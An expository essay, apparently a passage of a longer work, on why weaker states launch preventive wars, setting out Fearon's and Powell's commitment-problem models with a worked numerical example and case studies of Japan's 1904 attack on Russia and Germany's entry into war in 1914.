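# Weaker states that started wars to stop a widening power gap

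## Why a state might attack a rival stronger than itself

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its position relative to a rival to worsen if it waits. The idea is at least as old as Thucydides, who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC to Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. Most writing on such wars concerns leading states whose challengers are catching up, but some states have attacked rivals that were already ahead of them. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 and the United States and Britain in 1941; Germany went to war in 1914 against a coalition with more soldiers and more money; Pakistan sent fighters and then its army into Indian-held Kashmir in 1965. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States in the 1980s, although it was losing ground.

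### The puzzle

The weaker state in a war is the side with fewer military and economic resources when the fighting begins. It is usually more likely to lose, so it should be more anxious than its opponent to keep the peace. In the introduction to *Asymmetric Conflicts*, Paul (1994) observes that theorists had paid little attention to why such a state would strike first, although there are many examples. In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece attacked Turkey with a smaller combined force and won, so a weaker state's odds are not always hopeless. But even a state with fair odds needs a reason to fight rather than settle, because a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war.

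Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave this puzzle the form that later theorists adopted. In his example, two players are dividing 100 dollars, and either can start a fight for the whole sum, with even odds, that costs each of them 20 dollars. A fight is then worth 30 dollars to each player (half of 100, less 20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30 dollars. Changing Fearon's numbers to give one player only a 30 percent chance of winning makes a fight worth 10 dollars to that player and 50 to the other, so both prefer any split that gives the weaker player between 10 and 50 dollars. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, both prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. A lower *p* shifts this range down but does not eliminate it, so a weak state should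 accept a poor bargain rather than fight.

One reason two clear-headed governments may miss a bargain that both prefer to war is that each knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has a motive to bluff. A weaker state with a good plan of attack cannot prove how dangerous it is without revealing the plan. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when the prize cannot be split, as with a throne, the two sides could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result. The same inability to commit to an agreement also underlies preventive war.

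### Prevention, preemption and decline

A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, distinguishes preemption from preventive war by what the attacker wants. A government that preempts would rather have no war but thinks it has no choice, while a government that fights preventively wants a war soon to avoid a worse one later. Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), adds that a large first-strike advantage gives both sides an incentive to move first, whereas when power is shifting, only the side losing ground wants an early war and its rival would like to delay it.

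Some writers call an attack preemptive if the danger is immediate and preventive if it is remote. Van Evera objects that this hides the motive, which determines the remedy. Better warning systems can calm a government that fears a surprise attack next week, but not one that fears being weaker in ten years. Preventive motives also seem to be more common than preemptive ones. Fearon thinks so, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

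A declining state is one that is losing ground relative to a rival, whether it is still ahead or already behind. Decline is different from weakness, and a state can suffer from either alone. In the early Cold War, the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union but was declining relative to it, because the Soviet Union was acquiring nuclear weapons. A small state beside a large neighbour may be weak for a century without its odds getting worse, and a weak state whose odds are improving has good reason to wait. Decline also does not require one side to overtake the other. Levy points out that a limited shift can be enough to erode a state's bargaining position and provoke an attack.

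Levy thinks states that are both weaker than their rival and declining rarely choose preventive war, because the lower their chance of winning now, the weaker their motive to fight now. He names Japan in 1941 as an important exception.

### The commitment problem

A rising state that is still vulnerable has good reason to offer its rival concessions, now and in later years, to avoid being attacked. It can hand over only so much at once, so it has to promise the rest, and no court or police force stands above states to enforce the promise. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it can demand better terms, and its rival will have to accept them or fight at worse odds. The rising state cannot bind itself now not to use its later strength, a difficulty theorists call the commitment problem.

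Fearon works this out for two states that divide a prize in every period, without end. State A is rising, and its chance of winning a war is *p*₁ today and a higher *p*₂ from the next period on. In each period A names a division, and state B accepts it or goes to war. After the shift A will push its demand up to the point where B only just prefers accepting to fighting. The most A can do to keep the peace today is to give B the entire prize for one period. B attacks anyway if

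δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − δ)²,

where *c*B is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the next period compared with this one. In words, B fights when the coming fall in its chances is large compared with what a war would cost it.

B, the weaker state, may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it would have to accept a worse peace later. This doesn't depend on B mistrusting A's character, since in the model each side knows the other's motives perfectly and both would like to avoid the costs of war. Even a more honest government in A would be tempted to demand more once the balance of power had shifted. A could help prevent war by slowing its own rise or sharing the sources of its growing power. Fearon interprets the old European custom of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too,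 as a way of doing this.

Fearon's condition sets no minimum for B's strength. Whether B starts with a 70 percent chance of victory or a 40 percent chance, only the size of the drop in that chance and the cost of war matter. A state can therefore rationally start a war it thinks it will probably lose, because its future without the war may be worse.

Powell generalises the result. He asks what each state could secure for itself by fighting, and finds that peace must break down when

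δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

*M*₁ is what the rising state could secure, at time *t* and one period later; *M*₂ is what the declining state could secure; and *B* is everything there is to divide from now on. The left side is the size of the power shift, the change over time in each side's chance of winning, expressed in terms of what a war would bring. The right side is what peace saves, the part of the total that neither state could get by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the amount saved.

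For very patient states, and a war that destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, Powell's condition simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a fall of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the fall has to exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. Weak states are less likely to meet the condition because their chances have less room to fall. A state with a 40 percent chance of victory can fall by 40 points at most, so the condition cannot hold for it once war would destroy more than about 29 percent of the prize. For a state with a 10 percent chance, the limit is about 9 percent. Above these limits war can still happen, but some peaceful bargain would survive the shift in power. Below them, a large enough fall in the state's chances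 leaves no such bargain. This is a more exact version of Levy's point that such wars are rare because a weak state must expect both a large fall in its chances and a war that destroys little.

Powell also shows that preemption works through the same mechanism. When striking first is an advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its enemy, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Preemptive and preventive attacks are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

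### A worked example

Two states divide a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would settle the division for good. The weaker state would win a war today with probability 0.40, but from next year that probability drops to 0.20. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.5, whenever the war happens.

Fighting now is worth 0.40 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 to the weaker state. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival only has to offer what the weaker state could get by fighting then, which is 0.20 × 9 − 0.5 = 1.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.3, so the weaker state attacks, although it will probably lose.

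Both sides could do better than war. If the rival gave up 0.36 of the prize every year for ten years, the weaker state would collect 3.6, more than it expects from war, and the rival would keep 6.4, more than the 6 it could expect even from a war that cost it nothing. But next year the rival will be able to cut the weaker state's share to about 0.14 a year without provoking an attack. Both governments know this today, so the weaker state cannot rely on an offer of 0.36 a year.

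Two changes to the numbers make peace possible again:

| Chance of winning, now and from next year | Cost of war | War now is worth | Waiting is worth at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, then 0.20 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | War |
| 0.40, then 0.35 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.65 | Peace possible |
| 0.40, then 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace possible |

In the middle row the drop is small. The rival has to give up 0.85 of this year's prize to keep the peace, which is a lot for the stronger side to concede, but it still gains by doing so. In the bottom row the drop is as large as before and war is ruinous. A war next year would be worth less than nothing to the weaker state, so it would accept any terms then. Even so, one good year is better for it than fighting now.

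The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the weaker state's chance of winning falls from 0.40 to 0.20 in four yearly steps of 0.05, and war again costs 0.5, the rival can now offer enough each year to make waiting worthwhile, starting with 0.85 of the prize and then 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The weaker state ends up with the same poor odds as in the top row, but its rival has compensated it along the way.

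The top row rests on the assumption that the rival concedes only the minimum after the shift. If the weaker state could instead bargain for everything the rival would save by avoiding war, waiting would be worth 2.8 plus the rival's cost of war. The weaker state would still attack if that cost were below 0.7.

### Windows

Van Evera calls a period in which a state's relative strength is falling, or is about to fall, a window. It may be a window of opportunity, when a chance to attack is fading, or a window of vulnerability, when the state is becoming harder to defend. A state that expects to drop from dominance to helplessness faces both. Windows tempt the declining state to attack, lead states to rush diplomacy, and make agreements with the rising state look worthless. The declining state may attack because it thinks it can still fight on tolerable terms but soon won't be able to. Bismarck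 compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. Van Evera stresses that the state's belief may be wrong, since he thinks large windows are rare and governments often imagine them.

### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that war settles the matter for good, which may be the hardest assumption for a weaker state to meet. A weaker state can seldom destroy a stronger rival, so it is likely to choose a limited-aims strategy, seizing something quickly and then bargaining without defeating the enemy outright. The rival then survives and keeps growing. In a related objection, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that a theory of why wars start should also explain how fighting brings peace, and that commitment-problem theories do not. If winning a battle doesn't change the trend, the 3.5 in the example is too high and the case for attacking is weaker.

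The two governments in the example also agree on the odds, but real governments misjudge their own chances, their enemy's will and the speed at which power is shifting. Fearon concedes that such errors may matter a good deal, and says he knows of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, points out that all the continental great powers regarded 1914 as a favourable moment for war. In the model, one side's decline is the other's rise, so they could not all have been right.

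Attitudes to risk could also make an attack more likely. Fearon assumes that leaders dislike gambling or are indifferent to it. Levy cites research suggesting that people take larger risks when every option looks like a loss, and the leaders of a weaker, declining state are often in that position. Such leaders might attack even if the expected outcome of war were worse than that of peace.

Domestic politics can make a state more or less likely to attack. Powell describes a state with two factions, where the ruling faction is more likely to keep power if it fights and wins than if it settles. That faction may choose a war that leaves the country as a whole poorer. Levy notes that leaders also have a reason to hold back, because they answer for a war they start today, while their successors face the consequences of waiting. The example also assumes that peace costs nothing, but deterring a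 rival can be expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate route to war, in which a state fights because arming indefinitely would cost it more.

The calculation also leaves out honour and status. Some scholars count a war to stop a loss of prestige as preventive, but Levy reserves the term for military responses to a shift in military power because he thinks a looser definition mixes different causes. He knows of no war caused by the preventive motive alone and doubts there has been one.

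Finally, allies can change both a state's odds of winning and the trend in relative power. A declining state may have no need to fight if it finds a strong ally, but it has a reason to attack soon if it is about to lose one. Van Evera gives the example of Turkey, which attacked Russia in 1853 partly because it had British and French backing that might not last.

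## Japan's attack on Russia in 1904

On the night of 8 February 1904 Japanese destroyers attacked the Russian squadron at Port Arthur, a base that Russia leased from China on the Liaodong Peninsula. Japan declared war two days later. The country was much weaker than Russia, and its leaders attacked when they did because they expected the gap to widen if they waited. Japan won the war, and in September 1905 Russia accepted Japanese control of Korea and gave up Port Arthur and the southern half of the island of Sakhalin.

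### Strength on paper and strength in the Far East

Russia had about three times Japan's population. It made more than two million tonnes of steel a year, while Japan did not open its first large modern steelworks until 1901. Russia had a peacetime army of about a million men, several times the size of Japan's, and millions of reservists.

Little of Russia's strength was near the disputed territory. Russia had roughly 100,000 regular troops east of Lake Baikal when the war began, and Japan could land a larger army on the mainland within months. At sea, Japan had six modern battleships to Russia's seven in the Pacific, but it had more armoured cruisers and torpedo craft. Kottom (2025), in *Japan's Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, points out that Russia had also divided its ships between Port Arthur and Vladivostok, 625 miles apart. She dates Japan's lead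 in numbers to 1903 and describes it as temporary.

The Trans-Siberian Railway was one reason Japan's military advantage in the region would not last. Russia had started the line in 1891, and trains began to run through Manchuria to the Pacific in 1903. It was a single track with a gap at Lake Baikal, which troops had to cross by ferry or over the ice. Engineers closed the gap in the autumn of 1904 with a line around the southern shore. Each improvement shortened the time Japan would have before the main Russian army arrived.

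The other reason was Russia's shipbuilding programme. A new battleship and an armoured cruiser reached Port Arthur late in 1903, another battleship was on its way, and Baltic shipyards were building five more. Japan could not match this because its yards did not yet build battleships. British yards had supplied all six of its modern ones. The best it could do at short notice was to buy two armoured cruisers that an Italian yard was building for Argentina.

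According to Kottom, Japanese ministers agreed that Japan might lose even its national existence if it delayed war. She calls the attack preemptive, but the reasons she reports concern a gradual loss of advantage, which makes the war preventive.

### The failed bargain over Manchuria and Korea

Japan's distrust of Russia went back to 1895. Japan had just defeated China and taken the Liaodong Peninsula when Russia, France and Germany made it hand the peninsula back. Russia then leased the peninsula's ports, as Kawai recounts in *The Russo-Japanese War*. During the Boxer Rebellion, an uprising against foreigners in China, Russia sent in more troops and took over all of Manchuria. In April 1902 it promised China to withdraw them in three stages over eighteen months. It carried out the first stage, missed the deadline for the second and presented China with new demands.

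Foreign Minister Komura Jutarō referred to Russia's promise to evacuate Manchuria when he opened talks with Russia. In a telegram of 28 July 1903 to Kurino Shin'ichirō, the Japanese minister in St Petersburg, he wrote that Japan had held back while it could still hope for an evacuation, but that Russia's recent conduct compelled the belief that it meant to stay. The telegram is the first document in the Japanese Government's *Correspondence Regarding the Negotiations between Japan and Russia* (1904). Komura was even more worried about Korea, which he called "an important outpost in Japan's line of defence". He thought a permanent Russian presence on Korea's flank would make Russia the dominant power there "in any event". Japan therefore faced a commitment problem, because Russian assurances about Korea would count for little once Russia had an army beside it.

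The proposals that Kurino delivered on 12 August would have bound both states to respect the independence of China and Korea. Russia would recognise Japan's "preponderating interests" in Korea, including an exclusive right to advise its government and give it military help. In return, Japan would recognise Russia's special interests only in Manchurian railways, a much smaller concession than the one it sought.

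Kurino told Count Lamsdorff, the Russian foreign minister, that delay would make an agreement harder to reach. Lamsdorff replied that the Tsar had been away at manoeuvres and would soon be going abroad. He wanted to move the talks to Tokyo so that Admiral Alekseev, who governed Russia's Far Eastern territories from Port Arthur, could be consulted on the details. The two governments argued about the location for more than two weeks before Komura gave in on 9 September. Komura had also asked Russia to accept the Japanese proposals in principle as the basis for the talks, but Lamsdorff refused. The Japanese government published this correspondence in March 1904, when it needed to justify a war. The papers present Japan as patient, but the dates are hard to attribute to that bias.

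Russia's counter-proposals of October 1903 dealt almost entirely with Korea. Under them, Japan would accept that Manchuria lay outside its sphere of interest, refrain from using any Korean territory for strategic purposes, and agree to a neutral zone across northern Korea. The Hongkong Weekly Press (1904), summarising the official correspondence, reported Komura's reply that Japan could not understand why Russia wanted to exclude China from the engagement. The talks continued into the new year without settling the point. On 5 February 1904 Komura telegraphed Kurino to deliver a note severing diplomatic relations.

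Historians disagree about whether a settlement was within reach. Kato's *What Caused the Russo-Japanese War* (2007) surveys research from around the war's centenary. Chiba Isao found that even Komura and Prime Minister Katsura Tarō, whom earlier historians had described as set on war, hoped for an agreement until the end of 1903. Itō Yukio argues that the war might not have happened if the elder statesman Itō Hirobumi, who favoured conciliation, had not given up the leadership of the largest party in parliament in July 1903. Hirono Yoshihiko argues that diplomacy was likely to fail because, although Russia reduced its claims on Korea step by step, the two governments had such different ideas of what those claims were worth. Igor Lukoianov's work on the Russian court shows that in 1903 the Tsar was backing a group of courtiers who wanted to develop the Yalu River region on the Korean border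 and did not see Korea as something to trade for a free hand in Manchuria.

The dispute affects how far the war counts as preventive, though a government can both fear decline and want territory. Kato writes that the war was defensive if Japan fought over Korea and imperial if it fought over Manchuria. She thinks the two questions had become entangled in ways the participants did not clearly see. Japan later asked for both security in Korea and a share of Manchuria in its peace terms, which supports her view.

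### Misjudgement and distrust

Fearon's model of bargaining allows for both private information and commitment problems, and he uses 1904 to illustrate private information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war and doubted that Japan would dare to start one, so they saw little need to compromise. At the council that decided on war on 4 February, the Japanese army's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. The two estimates could not both be right, but Japan had no good way of correcting Russia's, because revealing its plans would have given up the surprise they depended on. Kottom adds that Nicholas II thought the Japanese racially inferior and discounted warnings from his own army intelligence and from his war minister, General Kuropatkin.

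This explains Russia's behaviour well. A Tsar who believed that Japan had an even chance of winning would have had a strong reason to answer its notes quickly and offer more. It explains the timing of Japan's attack less well. Japan's leaders understood Russia's strength, and if Russia's misjudgement had been the only obstacle, they could have kept talking or let a year of visible preparation change Russian minds. But they could not wait that long, and the chief of staff's proviso about attacking at once shows that he expected the odds to get worse.

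The commitment problem alone would not have made war certain either. Until late in 1903 Japan's leaders were ready to sign an agreement with a government they distrusted, probably because it would have given them more than a promise. With Russian consent to its military role in Korea, Japan could have strengthened its position there before the railway was finished. In Fearon's terms, Russia could have compensated Japan in advance with something hard to take back, but it saw no danger in refusing. On this reading, Russian overconfidence kept the offer too low, and the approaching shift in power stopped Japan from waiting for a better one. Removing either cause might have been enough to avoid war in 1904. The academic chapter *The Russo-Japanese War* gives a less hopeful account, in which both governments saw the conflict as zero-sum and any compromise as temporary. If so, a deal over Korea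 would only have postponed the war.

Paul, who uses 1904 as a detailed example in his study of weaker attackers, criticizes most explanations for stopping at the long-run politics of Russian expansion and Japan's need to resist it. Military historians have studied the war closely for lessons about strategy and weapons, but few have asked whether changes in either helped cause it. Paul has a point, because the quarrel was already nine years old by 1904, and explaining why Japan attacked that February requires looking at the ships and the railway as well.

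### The plan and the odds

Kawai writes that the Emperor, the government and the military leaders all knew that Japan could not overcome Russia in a head-on conflict. They planned for a war of about a year. The navy would destroy Russia's Pacific squadron in a surprise attack, and the army would strike at Liaoyang in southern Manchuria before Russia could concentrate its forces. Japan's leaders hoped that early defeats would drain the Russian government's will to fight. The strategy had limited aims and did not include a march on Moscow.

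The attack depended on keeping other powers out. France was Russia's ally, and Germany had joined the intervention of 1895. In January 1902 Japan had signed an alliance with Britain, under which each would stay neutral if the other fought one enemy, but would join the war if a second power entered against its ally. France therefore could not send Russia troops or ships without going to war with Britain. The treaty ran for five years, so this protection, too, was temporary. Britain also supplied intelligence and refused to let the Russian fleet take on coal in its colonies. London was one of the main markets for the loans that paid for the war.

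Japan wanted the United States to help end the war. Baron Kaneko Kentarō, who had studied at Harvard like President Theodore Roosevelt, went to America in March 1904 to win over public opinion. According to Hirano's *Political Strategies toward Ending the Sino-Japanese and Russo-Japanese Wars*, Roosevelt told Kaneko and the Japanese minister in Washington on 7 June that he was willing to mediate when the opportunity came. In July, five months into the war, Komura drafted peace terms. He acknowledged that Japan could hardly destroy Russia and proposed to negotiate after taking Port Arthur and winning at Liaoyang. Hirano, who works from the cabinet and foreign ministry papers, still doubts that Japan began the war with a specific idea of how to end it.

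Kaneko later recalled that the army gave itself an even chance of winning and that the navy expected to lose half its ships. According to Kawai, the Emperor worried about how he could apologise to his ancestors if Japan lost.

Under Powell's condition for very patient states, even odds justify a war that destroys a fifth of the prize only if the odds would otherwise fall below one in four. Japan's leaders could reasonably have feared such a fall. Their army had to cross the sea to fight on the mainland, and it could not do so if Russia's new battleships gained control of the sea.

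### How the war went

The attack on Port Arthur damaged the Russian squadron but did not destroy it, and the surviving ships stayed in the harbour, protected by its guns. The Japanese army had to take the fortress from the land side. General assaults in August and October 1904 failed with heavy losses, and Port Arthur fell on 1 January 1905, months behind schedule. Further north the Japanese won at Liaoyang, at the Shaho River and, in March 1905, at Mukden, where as many as 600,000 men fought, but the main Russian army escaped each time.

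Japan had more time before Russia's Baltic Fleet arrived than its planners had assumed, in part because Russia was slow to send the fleet. Kottom reports that the planners did not expect its ships to reach the Far East before October 1904. In September, Japanese diplomats in Europe sent home contradictory reports, one that the fleet had sailed and another that Russia had given up the idea for that year. JACAR, a Japanese centre for historical records, notes that both were wrong. The fleet left in the middle of October and took seven months to arrive. By then Russia had lost Port Arthur and the ships inside it, and the Japanese navy had had time to refit.

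On 27 and 28 May 1905 Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō fought the Baltic Fleet in the Tsushima Strait, between Japan and Korea. The Russians had 38 vessels, including eight battleships to Tōgō's four. The Japanese sank 19 ships and captured seven.

### Peace on the edge of exhaustion

After Mukden, Kawai writes, the Japanese army lacked the strength and weapons to pursue the retreating Russians. Some staff officers still wanted to push on to Harbin, the Russian base in northern Manchuria, and on 30 March Imperial General Headquarters adopted a plan to do so. General Kodama Gentarō, chief of staff of the army in Manchuria, returned to Tokyo and worked with colleagues to restrain the plan. On 8 April the cabinet decided to hold the ground Japan had won, give up the aim of destroying the Russian army, and seek peace as soon as circumstances allowed.

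Hirano thinks this ability to stop was decisive. Katsura was a general on active service from the same domain as Kodama, and the civil government could still overrule the army's plans. Hirano contrasts this with Japan's wars of the 1930s and 1940s, which its leaders found no way to end, although some had looked to 1904 as a precedent.

By then the trend Japan had feared was well under way. Russia's forces peaked at about 900,000 men during the war and Japan's at about 650,000. Russia could have gone on fighting, and after Mukden the Tsar still wanted to. The loss of the fleet changed his mind, along with strikes and uprisings at home that had begun after soldiers fired on unarmed demonstrators in St Petersburg in January 1905. According to the historical website Portsmouth Peace Treaty, he had also come to fear that the war would ruin Russia's finances and bring down his government. Japan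 had not caused most of this and could not have counted on it in February 1904.

Theodore Roosevelt formally proposed a conference on 9 June 1905, and both governments accepted within days. In July, before the delegates met at Portsmouth in New Hampshire, Japanese troops occupied Sakhalin to give Japan something to bargain with. Money was the hardest issue. At the end of July, Kaneko wrote to Roosevelt that Japan did not need an indemnity but that peace would be almost impossible unless Russia covered its war expenses. Russia refused to pay anything, and Japan gave way. The treaty of 5 September recognised Japan's position in Korea and transferred to it the lease of Port Arthur, the railway in southern Manchuria and the southern half of Sakhalin.

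Japan had sent more than a million soldiers to the continent. Almost 90,000 died in battle or of disease, and more than 150,000 were wounded. The war cost 1.7 billion yen, of which about 1.35 billion was borrowed, about two thirds of it abroad. Kawai judges that Japan, unlike Russia, no longer had the money, weapons or soldiers to continue. The government had not told the public this. On the day of the signing, a protest rally in Hibiya Park in Tokyo turned into a riot, disturbances spread across the country, and Katsura's cabinet later fell.

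The treaty left Russia with its army and its railway, and nothing in it prevented a war of revenge once Russia had recovered. But Russia turned its attention to the Balkans, and in 1907 it agreed with Japan to divide Manchuria into a Russian north and a Japanese south.

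## Germany in 1914

Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914 and on France on 3 August, and the next day its army invaded Belgium to reach France from the north. Britain entered the war over Belgium, so Germany faced three great powers. Japan, by contrast, had gone to war in 1904 under a treaty that kept other powers out. German leaders knew that the other side was larger, and several of them thought the odds would be worse by 1917. Historians disagree about how far that belief caused the war.

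### In what sense Germany was weaker

Germany was the strongest single power on the Continent, but it belonged to the weaker of two alliances. The figures below are rounded.

| | Peacetime army, 1914 (millions) | Field army after mobilisation (millions) | Output in 1913 (Germany = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.76 | 2.1 | 100 |
| Austria-Hungary | 0.48 | 1.3 | 40 |
| **Both** | **1.24** | **3.4** | **140** |
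| Russia | 1.42 | 3.4 | 100 |
| France | 0.83 | 1.8 | 60 |
| Britain | 0.25 | 0.16 | 95 |
| **All three** | **2.5** | **5.4** | **255** |

Russia also had far more men in reserve. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Civil Military Relations during World War I (Russian Empire)*, more than 6.5 million Russians were in the ranks by the end of 1914.

Germany would probably have been the favourite in a war against Russia alone. Russia matched German output only because it had more than twice as many people, and Germany made over three times as much steel. *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (Sergeev, 2014) describes the Russian general staff as pessimistic about fighting Germany until 1912. The staff's 1910 plan abandoned an early attack and gathered the armies deep inside European Russia.

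Berlin worried that its army was declining in size and speed relative to the combined armies of Russia and France, though Germany was not falling behind economically. The Overshoot's *Russia's Industrialization and WWI* compares it with France, whose economy was about the same size in 1870. By 1913 Germany's was 64 percent larger, almost entirely because its population had grown faster.

Without Britain, the economic balance was much closer to even, with the two alliances' outputs at about 140 and 160 on the scale above. Some German leaders hoped Britain would stay out. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) quotes Gottlieb von Jagow, the state secretary who ran the Foreign Office, predicting in February 1914 that the German fleet would make the British think twice about protecting France. A German government that believed this could see its side as outnumbered but still having a chance.

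### The Great Programme and the Schlieffen Plan

The German army meant to make up for its smaller numbers with speed. Its war plan was named after Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until 1906. Most of the army would march west through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, while a small force held the east. The troops in the west would then cross Germany by rail to fight the Russians.

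The Schlieffen Plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Germany could leave its eastern border thinly held only while the Russian army was still assembling, so it had to attack in the west as soon as Russia began to mobilise. Marc Trachtenberg's main article in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) quotes the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warning in July 1914 that once Russia mobilised, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it had to strike at once to have any chance of winning.

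Russia was reducing the time its army needed to mobilise. In 1906 German intelligence thought this would take thirty days. Sergeev reports that by 1913 Russia's own staff put the time at thirteen to fifteen days, against twelve for Germany and sixteen for Austria-Hungary, although troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia would need forty. General Danilov, the staff's quartermaster-general, calculated that Germany's attack on Paris under the Schlieffen Plan would give Russia about sixty days to overrun East Prussia. The plan Russia adopted in 1912 sent its armies forward before mobilisation was complete.

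Russia's next step was the Great Programme, a four-year plan to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army, along with more artillery. The Tsar approved it in October 1913, but the ministries needed more than half a year to agree on the details, and it became final only on 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination at Sarajevo. In 1913 France also agreed to let Russia borrow up to 500 million francs a year in Paris for five years, in return for a promise to enlarge its army and build railways towards the German frontier.

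By about 1917, a much larger Russian force could have reached the border within two or three weeks. The small German army in the east could not have held it off for the six weeks that the campaign in France required. Germany would have had to split its forces from the start and would have been too weak to win quickly on either front. Van Evera adds that this looked so alarming partly because most European officers believed that attackers had the advantage. If they do, a small change in the ratio of forces produces a large change in who can conquer whom.

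Germany's strategy had made the problem worse. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee traces how the Schlieffen Plan shaped Germany's motive for preventive war. An army that planned to defend in the west and fight in the east would have had less to fear if Russia mobilised a few days faster. But in 1913 the general staff stopped preparing its alternative plan for an eastern campaign, which left it with only the Schlieffen Plan.

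Germany also had the means to build a larger army. Niall Ferguson calculates that it spent about 3.5 percent of its national income on defence on the eve of the war, and argues that it could and should have spent more. He blames German politics, since the central government had little power to raise direct taxes. A 1913 law had added about 130,000 men to the army, and France had responded by lengthening military service from two years to three.

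### What German leaders said before and after the war

The earliest of the much-quoted documents is a diary entry by Admiral Georg von Müller, chief of Kaiser Wilhelm II's naval cabinet, about a conference on 8 December 1912. The entry appears in German History in Documents and Images' *The "War Council" (December 1912)*. The Kaiser had just learned that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it, and he summoned his senior military and naval advisers to the palace. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, said that he considered war inevitable, "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz wanted to delay it by eighteen months for the navy's sake. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, while the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's rivals could afford to arm faster.

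In *War of Illusions* (1969) the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer treated this meeting as a decision for war, with only the date postponed. John Röhl writes in his chapter *Dress rehearsal in December* that few documents on imperial Germany have caused as much of a stir as Müller's entry. The entry is excellent evidence of Moltke's opinion, because Müller was in the room, but weak evidence of a decision. Müller wrote that the meeting had almost no results and that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum that would put the blame for war on Russia or France. The chancellor, Bethmann, was not there. Six days later, when the service ministers brought him armament proposals that followed from the meeting, he called them "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbade any press campaign for them. Almost all historians have since abandoned Fischer's reading, and in 1988 Fischer denied that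 he had ever held it.

In the spring of 1914 Moltke told Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years they would be so strong that he did not know how he could deal with them. He wanted Jagow to direct policy towards an early war. Jagow wrote this down only after Germany's defeat, when he had an interest in showing that the pressure had come from the army, and he added that he had refused. But the account agrees with what Moltke had said in 1912 and with the memoirs of Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, who met Moltke in May 1914. Conrad asked what Germany would do if the attack in the west failed and the Russians came from the east. Moltke shrugged, said he would do what he could, and admitted that Germany was not superior to the French.

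Jagow's own view is clearest in an official letter of 18 July 1914 to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, who disliked the policy of backing Austria. Jagow wrote it during the crisis, so hindsight did not affect it. He said that Russia was not yet ready to strike but would be in a few years, when it would crush Germany by the number of its soldiers. He expected Germany's own alliance to weaken steadily in the meantime. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shirk the fight if it came.

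Fischer summarised Jagow's letter as a call to fight Russia before it was too late. Trachtenberg shows that Fischer added things the letter did not say, including a struggle between "Teuton and Slav". Jagow argued that Russia would stay out of the war because it was weak, so Austria could deal with Serbia alone. Trachtenberg is right about the text, but Russia's weakness supported both arguments. If Russia stayed out, Austria would win a local victory, and if it came in, Germany would be fighting it sooner, which Jagow thought better than later. He therefore had less reason to fear Russian intervention in 1914 than he expected to have a few years later.

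The diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, gives the closest view of the chancellor's thinking, because Riezler stayed with him at his country house in early July. On 7 July Riezler recorded Bethmann's fear that the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. Bethmann also expected a European war to overturn everything that existed. The next day Riezler noted Bethmann's view that Germany had a prospect of winning if war came from the east, so that Germany fought for Austria and not the other way round. Bethmann also thought that if the Tsar backed down or France restrained him, Germany might split the alliance against it.

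Karl Dietrich Erdmann published Riezler's diary in 1972. In 1983 the historian Bernd Sösemann pointed out that the July 1914 entries are on loose sheets, while those for other periods are in bound notebooks, and suspected that Riezler had rewritten them later. Erdmann defended the entries as authentic. If Riezler did rewrite them, they are weak evidence of Bethmann's exact words, but the ideas in them match Jagow's letter and the policy Bethmann followed.

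In February 1918, seven months after losing office, Bethmann told Conrad Haussmann, a liberal member of the Reichstag, that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", according to Haussmann's notes. He said the generals had told him that war was still possible without defeat, but would not be in two years. He gave the historian Friedrich Thimme much the same account in 1919. Bethmann had a motive to shift responsibility to the generals, and after millions of deaths he may have found comfort in believing the war had been necessary. But because he was defending his reputation, he had little reason to invent an admission that contradicted Germany's official account of a defensive war.

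### From Sarajevo to Belgium

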